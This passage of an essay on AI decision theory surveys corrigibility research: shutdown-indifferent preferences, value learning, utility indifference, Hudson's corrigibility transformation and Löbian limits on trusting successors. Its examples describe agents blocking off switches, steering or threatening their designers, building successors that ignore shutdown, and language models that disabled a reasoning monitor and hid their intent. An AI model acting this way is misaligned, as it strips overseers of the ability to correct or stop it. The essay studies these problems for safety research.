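But the machine doesn't have to settle on one exchange rate. Suppose it decides only that a staple is worth between half a paperclip and two paperclips, and allows any swap that is a gain at every rate in that range. It will then accept both of the customer's swaps and get the full benefit, but still have no preference between one paperclip and one staple. Less generous offers would give it more reason to narrow the range. If each swap added 3 of one item and took away 2 of the other, the machine would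 refuse both, although allowing both would add half a paperclip and half a staple on average. How far it should narrow the range depends on which offers it expects.

In some cases, completing the preferences doesn't help. Thornley imagines a designer choosing preferences for a short-sighted agent that will have to pick A or B. In one possible future, picking B would later let the agent trade up to A+, so picking A wastes an opportunity. In the other, picking A would later let it trade up to B+, so picking B wastes one. If the two futures are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of picking wrongly whether it always picks A, always picks B or chooses at random. If the first future has a probability of 60%, always picking B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%. The designer therefore gains by completing the preferences only if some opportunities are more likely than others.

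The case for the pizza deal also depends on how an agent with incomplete preferences should compare gambles. If John and David look at the overall odds, the deal is clearly better, because it replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni. But they could instead go through the possibilities one by one. Where they would have had mushroom, the deal gives them anchovy, and where they would have had anchovy, it gives them either anchovy or pepperoni. As a committee, they rank neither mushroom nor pepperoni against anchovy, so the deal never gives them something they prefer to what they would have had. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends going by the overall odds when the two approaches conflict. But an agent that went case by case could turn down the deal without making a mistake by its own standards.

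Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses. Their committee members ignore the future when they vote on trades but consider it when they sign the deal. This makes more sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets the agent's preferences beforehand. The members might also disagree about which offers are likely, and there may then be no probabilities that both would accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the deal may have to be a commitment to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences, which brings them closer to Thornley's position.

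### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly in response to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences as a safety measure. Many goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, and it is hard to make the agent indifferent because a small bonus is enough to break indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one if it comes with a single extra paperclip. If the agent instead has a large enough gap in its preferences between the two lives, the extra paperclip won't make it prefer the long one.

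In the 2025 version of the proposal, Thornley suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. A POST agent might prefer a two-day life with 20 paperclips to a two-day life with 19, but has no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so "no preference" means that the agent would choose between them at random. He and his co-authors have trained simple agents to do this by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length.

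An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. But Thornley argues that a capable agent will never be certain how long it will run, so its actions can only change the odds of running for any given time. He assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them, just as someone who likes all the flavours at an ice-cream shop equally won't bribe the assistant to rig the wheel that picks one. From these premises he derives a condition he calls Neutrality, under which the agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run.

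Suppose a machine can spend one paperclip to block its off switch.

| Option | Paperclips in a one-day life | Paperclips in a two-day life | Chance of a two-day life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Block the switch | 9 | 19 | 99% |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser expects 10.1 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 18.9 if it blocks the switch, so it blocks the switch. Blocking the switch would leave a POST agent with one paperclip fewer whether it lives one day or two, so it allows shutdown.

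### Would they edit the gap away?

Thornley argues that a POST agent would have no reason to complete its preferences to avoid money pumps, because it could avoid them by sticking to its plans. But the agent also needs a reason to keep its preferences incomplete, and in his exchange with Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley conceded that the usual argument for goal preservation doesn't provide one. An agent with a preferential gap between X and Y has no objection to choosing X, which is what it would do if it acquired a preference for X.

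He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that the agent may object to other choices its new preference would lead it to make. For example, if the machine with the off switch rewrote itself to value a longer life, it would spend a paperclip on blocking the switch. By its present preferences, it would be one paperclip worse off whether it ran for one day or two, so it would refuse the rewrite.

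But this does little to protect the gap. If someone offered the machine two finished paperclips for accepting the rewrite, it would accept, because it would end up with 11 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. The machine that valued only the total number of paperclips needed an offer of 901 to give up its goal. If blocking the switch were free, the POST agent would not object to the rewrite and might accept it at random. Thornley also considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he wrote that he wouldn't want to rely on this.

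In a discussion of Petersen's theorems, Wentworth raised a different worry. He treated an agent with Thornley's kind of gap as having two parts, one that cares about what happens if the off switch is pressed and one that cares about what happens if it isn't. The parts might agree to get the switch pressed in some situations and to keep it from being pressed in others.

For example, suppose a machine's wire arrives early in half of all weeks and late in the other half. The owner doesn't know which kind of week it is and shuts the machine down midweek half the time.

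| Wire | Paperclips if the machine stops midweek | Paperclips if it runs all week |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 100 |
| Late | 0 | 200 |

If the machine leaves the switch alone, it makes an average of 50 paperclips in short weeks and 150 in full weeks. If it instead plans to stop midweek whenever the wire is early and block the switch whenever the wire is late, it makes 100 in every short week and 200 in every full week. This plan is better for both lengths, and the overall chance of shutdown is still one half. A neutral machine would therefore prefer this plan, even though it means resisting its owner in every week with late wire. Ruling the plan out would require a further condition.

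A machine that decided only after learning when the wire had arrived would not pay to block the switch, because by then blocking it would only change the odds of a short week versus a full one. Being able to commit to a plan protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, but here it also lets the machine resist shutdown without completing its preferences.

Petersen replied to Wentworth that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent acts, and that an agent with one incomplete set of preferences isn't the same as a committee. He agreed that collusion would be a major problem for anyone building such an agent out of separate parts. Another participant objected that a single agent could notice the same opportunity and take it, even without separate parts. They did not resolve the disagreement.

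### Judging a repair by the preferences that need it

The arguments about gaps assume that an agent can tell whether a rewrite would be an improvement. This is harder for an agent whose preferences conflict with each other. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the original. If the program prefers not to waste money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and more coherent programs may outcompete it.

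Yet Grace adds in a footnote that it isn't clear whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform "by its own lights". The creature has to judge any reform by its existing incoherent preferences, and it isn't obvious that these will favour becoming more coherent over staying the same or becoming less coherent. She guesses that such creatures often do want to reform in practice.

Omohundro's example of a traveller shows why an agent might or might not complete its preferences. Suppose the traveller is in Memphis and can rewrite herself to stop preferring Chicago to Memphis, so that she stays there. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on how many moves she would otherwise make.

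| Moves without the rewrite | Where she ends up | Her verdict on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chicago, with $100 less | Rejects it, because she would rather pay $100 and live in Chicago |
| 2 | New York, with $200 less | Accepts it, because she prefers Memphis and saves money |
| 3 | Memphis, with $300 less | Accepts it, because she gets the same city and saves money |

She has a clear reason to change her preferences if she expects to move through the whole cycle, but not if she expects to make only one move. She also has no stable way to choose where to settle, because she prefers Chicago to Memphis, New York to Chicago, and Memphis to New York.

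An agent with gaps in its preferences may not have any conflict to resolve. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Wentworth and Lorell's committee is like the second couple, since both members want something better and are blocking each other. Thornley hopes for an agent more like the first couple, one that doesn't care how long it runs. His definition of "no preference" doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because an agent might choose at random whether it doesn't care or has two parts that want different things.

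## Can an agent learn new values or accept correction and still approve of itself?

Thornley designed his agents so that people could shut them down. Designers may also want to teach an agent new values after they switch it on, because they are unlikely to describe the right ones fully in advance. They may be able to teach an agent that protects its utility function if learning only informs the function rather than replacing it.

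### Replacing a goal and learning about one

Suppose an office machine can make either 100 paperclips or 100 staples tomorrow. Its owner wants only one of the two and will say tonight which one. The machine assigns a 60% probability to the answer being paperclips.

A "goal-switcher" starts with a utility function that counts paperclips. If the owner says "staples", its program replaces that function with one that counts staples. A "value learner" has the same utility function throughout, which counts whichever of the two the owner wants. Both machines make paperclips if they hear nothing, and otherwise make what the owner asks for. They behave differently if they get a chance to delete the code that responds to the owner's request.

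| Design | Value of keeping the code | Value of deleting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-switcher | 60 | 100 | Deletes it |
| Value learner | 100 | 60 | Keeps it |

The goal-switcher counts only paperclips when it decides, and the answer has a 40% chance of stopping it from making any. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn that a realistic agent will want to become a non-learner if learning changes its utility function. The value learner counts whichever item the owner wants. Without the answer, it would make paperclips and be right 60% of the time, so it would sacrifice up to 40 useful items to hear the answer.

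Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out rules for a value learner. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent assigns a probability to each of several utility functions and has a rule for revising these probabilities as it acts and observes. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would have if that future came about. If *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, the value of an action *a* is

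Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)],

where the first sum covers all histories and the second covers all the candidate utility functions *U*. The agent's opinion about which function is correct can change completely, but this formula stays the same, so its preferences are static.

In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky calls the fixed part a "meta-utility function". He imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study political history, and its function already specifies how the facts it learns there affect the value of cake. A value learner can therefore approve of its own learning for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would approve of a better map of the world's steel mines.

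### Steering the answer

An agent that wants an answer may still try to influence it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection.

Suppose an agent's designer is equally likely to tell it to adopt value A or value B. A is easier to satisfy, so the agent expects a utility of 10 if it adopts A but only 2 if it adopts B. If it counts its future satisfaction by the values it will have then, asking honestly has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Getting the designer to say "A" would give it 10, so the agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility to bring that about. Armstrong suggests it could ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, or wait until the person answering was tired. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

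If the agent used its present values to judge its later actions, it could have a reason to avoid learning what it should value. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, so it gives each a weight of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which it should value, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 by its present values. It therefore avoids asking, much as the goal-switcher deletes its own learning code.

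Armstrong's solution has two parts. The agent should judge its future actions by the values it will have then, and it should be unable to shift those values in a direction it can predict. For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[P(*u* is correct) after *a*] = P(*u* is correct) now.

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". A similar rule applies to beliefs about ordinary facts. For example, someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will leave her 90% sure of rain should already be 90% sure.

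Honest asking satisfies the condition. The agent's probability for A will become either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so on average it will stay at one half. Steering the answer would raise that probability to 1, which the condition forbids. An agent that met the condition would learn nothing from an answer it had arranged, so its probability for A would stay at one half. Its best plan would then be to pursue A. If pursuing A is worth nothing when B is correct, this plan is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 6 for asking honestly, so the agent no longer has a reason to steer the answer.

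This condition is still not enough when a message mixes values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one item or only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy item, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learned that the correct value was the hard item, it would make one of those and get 1. It would therefore avoid a reliable adviser who was about to tell it that the hard item was correct, even though the advice would leave its average probabilities for cakes and deaths at one half each.

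Armstrong's full condition closes this gap by requiring the same equality given any fact, such as "cakes are hard to make". If the agent can predict that asking will link the correct value to the hard item, it must already believe in that link. It will then make the hard item whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the adviser. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met this condition and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

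In effect, the condition requires the agent to treat the correct values as something its actions can't change, just as they can't change who shot Kennedy. An agent would violate the condition if its fixed rule was that the correct value is whatever the designer says when asked. That agent could make A correct by getting the designer to say "A". It would still approve of itself, because its fixed rule favors steering the designer. An agent can therefore be reflectively consistent and still manipulate the person it learns from.

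### When the learning rule is wrong

A value learner has the same reason to protect its learning rule as a paperclip maximiser has to protect its goal, which is a problem if the designers got the rule wrong. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair a broken off switch, or at least to report it, and it makes sure anything it builds is corrigible too.

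One reply is that an agent will accept correction if it is unsure what its goal should be. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) cites a model of this, the off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The agent in this model tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that person values. It accepts a shutdown request because the request is evidence that shutting down is best.

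Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disconnects its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch connected, and the owner knows which plans are bad and stops only those, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine has a reason to leave it connected.

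This reason weakens as the machine learns. Suppose the owner judges plans correctly only 95% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of disconnecting the switch | Value of leaving it connected |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The machine will disconnect the switch once its confidence in the plan exceeds the owner's reliability. If it were 99% confident and the owner pressed the switch, it would still think there was an 84% chance that the owner was wrong. Once an agent has learned all it can from people, their objections give it no reason to stop.

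If the machine has learned the right values, disconnecting the switch may do little harm, because the owner would usually be wrong when the two disagreed. The danger is greater if the machine is confident because its learning rule is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and who expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. It can be very uncertain about what satisfies people without doubting that satisfaction is what counts. Similarly, Yudkowsky's agent would learn nothing about who shot Kennedy from an order to stop eating cake.

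Hudson mentions two more limits. When the agent has only partial information, a request to shut down may not show that shutting down is best. The argument also assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and how to ensure this is an open problem.

Soares and colleagues expect penalties, another obvious remedy, to fail. An agent that benefits from misleading its programmers but loses utility for "deception" has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

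### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues studied a simple form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal unless the button was pressed, and to build only successors that obey the button.

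A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. If shutting down is worth 20 paperclips to the machine, its expected value is 60, and it would give up nearly 40 paperclips to block the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the machine's prospects change, and if it acquires a second factory, 100 will be too low.

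Utility indifference adjusts an agent's reward as its prospects change. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation.

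In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, *N* is the agent's normal utility and *S* is a utility function that rewards shutting down safely. The agent's overall utility is:

- *N*, if nobody presses the button.
- *S* + E[*N* if nobody presses] − E[*S* if someone presses], if someone does.

The two added terms compensate the agent for the normal utility it loses and cancel whatever it expects to gain from *S*. They depend on what the agent did before someone pressed the button, so it can't change them afterwards. After the press, it can increase its utility only by increasing *S*, which means shutting down. Before the press, it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to change the odds of a press.

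However, the method also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button, which can have strange results. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. Since the method gives it the same expected utility when the button *is* pressed, it values the arm at 10 and builds it. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of "managing the news", and suggest that calculating the expectations differently might solve the problem.

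They consider it harder to make the agent pass on its shutdown behaviour. In their example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button reduces normal utility by one unit, while machinery that ignores the button would do damage valued at −1,000 under *S*.

| Software | Utility if nobody presses | *S* if someone presses | Utility if someone presses, after compensation |
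|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 0 + 99 − 0 = 99 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button. It would do so even if the damage were a million times worse, because the compensation cancels any expected loss. It would also remove the shutdown behaviour from its own code if this gained it one unit of normal utility.

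If keeping the behaviour had no disadvantage, the agent would approve of successors both with and without it, much like the satisficer. If keeping it had even a slight disadvantage, the agent would prefer a successor without it, so the behaviour would not even be reflectively consistent. This construction doesn't achieve the aim described in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a "reflectively consistent off-switch" that an AI wants to preserve even when it can modify itself.

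Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. Before anyone presses the button, the agent is supposed to do exactly what best serves its normal goal, but that goal gives it no reason to use resources on machinery that would obey the button. They also can't simply require the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

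Armstrong extended the method to replacing a goal. When designers replace utility function *u* with *v*, the agent's utility from then on is *v* − E[*v*] + E[*u*]. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 500 staples if its designers switch its goal to staples. After the switch, its utility is the number of staples minus 500 plus 100, so its expected utility is still 100. It therefore has no reason to block or seek the change.

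But before the change, the machine also gives no weight to the goal it is about to receive. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. On the evening before its designers switched it to staples, it would wreck a staple factory to make one more paperclip. It would also plan as if the switch would never happen. If it could make 10 paperclips today or 12 next week, it would wait, and then make none because by next week its goal would be staples.

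Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If the AI gained access to its own off switch, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

### Rewarding the choice instead of the result

Hudson offers a way to make almost any goal corrigible. He first lets the agent refuse updates to its goal without penalty. The agent then cares only about a reward it receives as soon as it chooses an action, before carrying it out. This reward is the value its original goal would give the action if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them.

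In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 by the detour, and the direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a request. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent scores its options as follows.

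| Route | Response to a request | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button | Refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button | Accept | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent would take the direct route and refuse to shut down. If its designers simply forbade refusals, it would take the detour. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts any request. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation, and doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update. The comparison assumes that two agents that act alike cause the same results even if their goals differ.

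The transformed agent also has no reason to tamper with its goal, because it receives its reward before any tampering could take effect. But it has little reason to preserve its corrigibility either. When it scores an action, it assumes it will pursue its original goal from then on. A rewrite that restored the original goal and removed its willingness to accept updates would therefore score the same as leaving its code alone, if the rewrite used no resources.

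Hudson extends the method to successors. The agent can also refuse updates to anything it builds, and it loses more than it could ever gain if it creates an agent without the same property. Hudson proves that corrigibility then passes to each new generation, assuming the designers know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't try to define these actions in general, but suggests that for now they could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. If the designers' list left out the software for heavy machinery, the agent could again write software that ignored the button to save one unit of utility.

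The usual argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to Hudson's agent, which uses predictions about the future to calculate its reward but doesn't care whether they come true. Hudson also considers agents whose choices are never affected by the possibility that someone will interrupt them partway through an action. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a goal that rewards the choice and not its results can produce this behaviour. An agent that cares about results may therefore be unable to accept some kinds of correction.

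Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding problems that a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they were able to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1% and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but they still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time. Hudson described the goal in the prompt and did not train the models on it, so the experiment shows that they can follow such a goal but not that they would keep it if they could modify themselves.

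### When the world model changes

An agent can also lose track of its goal by learning more about the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its utility function has nothing to evaluate. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the agent has to translate its goal into the new model's ontology, the set of things and states the model contains, before it can plan.

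His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The most natural translation of its goal is still to stand at the right end.

The choice is harder if the agent's goal was to stand in the third cell from the left. In a four-cell corridor, this is also the cell next to the right end, but in a five-cell corridor the cell next to the right end is cell 4. Suppose the agent can build a successor that aims for the third cell from the left or one that aims for the cell next to the right end. Both goals match the old one in every situation the agent's old model could represent, so deciding to keep the same goal doesn't settle which successor to build.

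De Blanc proposes using the translation that lets the old and new models predict each other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of his ten runs, new cell 4 matched old cell 3 almost exactly, while the new middle cell was about equally likely to match old cell 2 or old cell 3. If the agent's goal was to stand in old cell 3, this translation would give the five new cells utilities of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to new cell 4. But the program found several different solutions from different random starting values. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

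Designers can avoid the problem by defining utility by the agent's observations, since these don't change when its model does. AIXI does this by maximising the numbers it receives through its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He suggests that designers could instead write a utility function for one model they understand and give the agent a fixed rule for translating that function into all the other models. The agent would have a complete utility function from the start and could approve of learning a better model, just as a value learner approves of hearing the owner's answer. But the designers would have to choose the rule before they knew what the agent would discover. An agent whose rule led it to cell 3 would have as much reason to protect that rule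 as one whose rule led it to cell 4.

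## Can an agent be sure that its successor will keep its goals?

Wanting to keep a goal is not enough, as Arbital points out, because an agent may not know which rewrites would preserve it.

Suppose the paperclip machine can choose from a hundred upgrades at the end of day 1. Each would raise its output from 100 to 110 paperclips a day, but ten of them would also replace its goal, and it can't tell which ten. Installing one at random gives an expected total of 100 + 0.9 × 990 = 991 paperclips, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing. The machine therefore turns down all hundred, including the ninety that would have kept its goal. If it could reliably tell them apart, it could install one of the ninety and make 90 more paperclips than by doing nothing.

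### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent can check whether a simple successor will keep its goals by working out everything the successor would do, but this doesn't work for a successor that is better at planning than the agent. If the agent could predict each of that successor's decisions, it could already make those decisions and would have little need for a successor.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the problem with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it searched possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. Reasoning this way about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict is called Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer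 Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters smarter than their author.

In the formal theory, an agent may rely on statements like "every action my successor takes will have passed a certain test", but not on statements like "my successor will first buy steel and then build a furnace".

Standard planning methods break this rule. In backward induction, an agent works out its best final decision in every possible situation, then the one before, and so on back to the present. *Vingean Reflection*, notes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, points out that an agent with limited computing power can't do this. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions.

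### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act only on mathematical proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it hard for such an agent to justify trusting a successor by proving one general statement about everything the successor will do.

Let T be a system for proving theorems that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The symbol ⊢ also means "proves", but we use it when we talk about T from outside. Löb's theorem is:

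If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T proves φ itself. Proving the "if" statement for every φ would give a general guarantee that T's proofs are reliable, but T can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway.

To see why, let φ be "the bridge is safe" and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. We can use Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to write a sentence ψ that means "if ψ is provable in T, then the bridge is safe".

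1. T can check its own proofs, so it proves that if ψ is provable, then "ψ is provable" is provable too.
2. ψ and "ψ is provable" together imply that the bridge is safe. T therefore proves that if ψ is provable, then "the bridge is safe" is provable.
3. By our assumption, if "the bridge is safe" is provable, then the bridge is safe. T therefore proves that if ψ is provable, then the bridge is safe.
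4. But that is exactly what ψ means, so T has proved ψ.
5. Since T has proved ψ, it can also prove that ψ is provable. By step 3, it follows that the bridge is safe.

T's proof of this conclusion uses no information about the bridge, and the same steps would prove "0 = 1". A system that could prove that all its own proofs are correct could therefore prove anything, including that every action is both safe and disastrous.

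### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action *a* only if the theory T proves *a* → G, meaning that if it takes *a*, its goal G will be achieved. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs much faster.

1. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that if the successor takes some action *b*, then T proves *b* → G.
2. To approve of the successor, the agent needs to conclude that *b* → G is true, whatever *b* turns out to be.
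3. Getting from the first statement to the second requires □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions *b* for which it already proves *b* → G.

The agent would therefore have to check each of its successor's possible actions itself, in advance. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, can also affect a Gödel machine, which installs a rewrite only after proving it useful.

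The agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve of a successor that uses T₂, which can approve of one that uses T₁, which can approve of one that uses T₀. But an agent that uses T₀ can't approve of any successor that relies on proofs in T₀. An agent that started with T₁₀₀ could hand over a hundred times. Each successor might be faster and better informed than the one before, but it could justify fewer actions.

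An agent may not even be able to approve of itself. *Vingean Reflection* calls this the AI suicide problem. Most agents that must prove their actions safe would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe if they keep running.

### A chain that never ends

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way to extend the series of proof systems forever, with each system trusting the next. They call it Marcello's Waterfall, after Herreshoff's first name. It allows an agent to have an unlimited line of descendants, but the agent still has to change its proof system at every step. *Vingean Reflection* calls it undesirable for an agent to want to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code.

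The waterfall also leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button on some day, no matter which. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version, but it may wait only if it can prove that one of its versions will press the button.

On Monday, the agent reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or wait. Tuesday's version will wait only if it has proved that a later version will press the button, and Monday's version trusts Tuesday's proofs. Monday's version concludes that some version will press the button either way, so it is allowed to wait. Each later version reasons the same way about the next, so no version ever presses the button, and the conclusion each one proved is false.

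The agent needs to trust a successor enough to hand over to it, but not so much that the agent can pass on a task forever. A modified design, the Consistency Waterfall, meets both conditions but still requires a rewrite at every step.

### Leaving a number unspecified

Another solution, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same proof system. It adds to the system a symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The agent acts only if it can prove that things will stay safe for κ steps. The system also includes a limited assumption that its own proofs are reliable: if it proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

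Suppose an agent is about to hand over to an exact copy of itself, which will start one step later. The copy will act only if it proves that things will stay safe for the next κ steps. The agent can conclude that things will stay safe for at least κ − 1 steps after the copy starts. If the agent also proves that its own first step is safe, that makes κ steps in all, so the handover meets the agent's own requirement for acting. The copy can approve another copy in the same way.

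This approach avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because the system doesn't assume that whatever it proves is true, only that a slightly weaker version is. From outside the system, we can replace κ with any number, such as a million, and everything the system proves about κ will still be true. But the system can't prove that κ is greater than zero.

That restriction prevents the agent from procrastinating. κ doesn't appear in the goal of pressing a button on some day, and the agent could rely on tomorrow's version of itself only if it could prove that κ was greater than zero. It therefore needs some other proof that it will achieve its goal, and the easiest way to get one is to press the button today.

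The drawback is that the agent trusts itself about only some of its goals. *Vingean Reflection* describes two situations in which this matters. In one, an agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action after proving it safe. Imitating the copy would save time, but a polymorphic agent can't do this because it trusts copies only about later decisions. A commenter replied that such imitation might be dangerous. An agent told that it was about to take some action might conclude that it had proved the action safe, and take it for that reason. The notes therefore specify that the copy must have reached its decision without imitating anyone.

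In the other situation, an agent has to trust its own past reasoning. It is short of memory, so it writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can conclude that it proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it can't infer from this that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested that an agent could act on "it is provable that φ" as if it were φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This makes the notebook usable but doesn't solve the original problem of approving a successor.

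### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that maximises expected utility only needs to expect better results from handing over to a successor than from carrying on itself. It doesn't need a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. Suppose the paperclip machine makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 95% of them right, and it expects a successor with the same goal to get 99% right. It should expect 40 more correct decisions a year from handing over, even if it can't identify any of them in advance.

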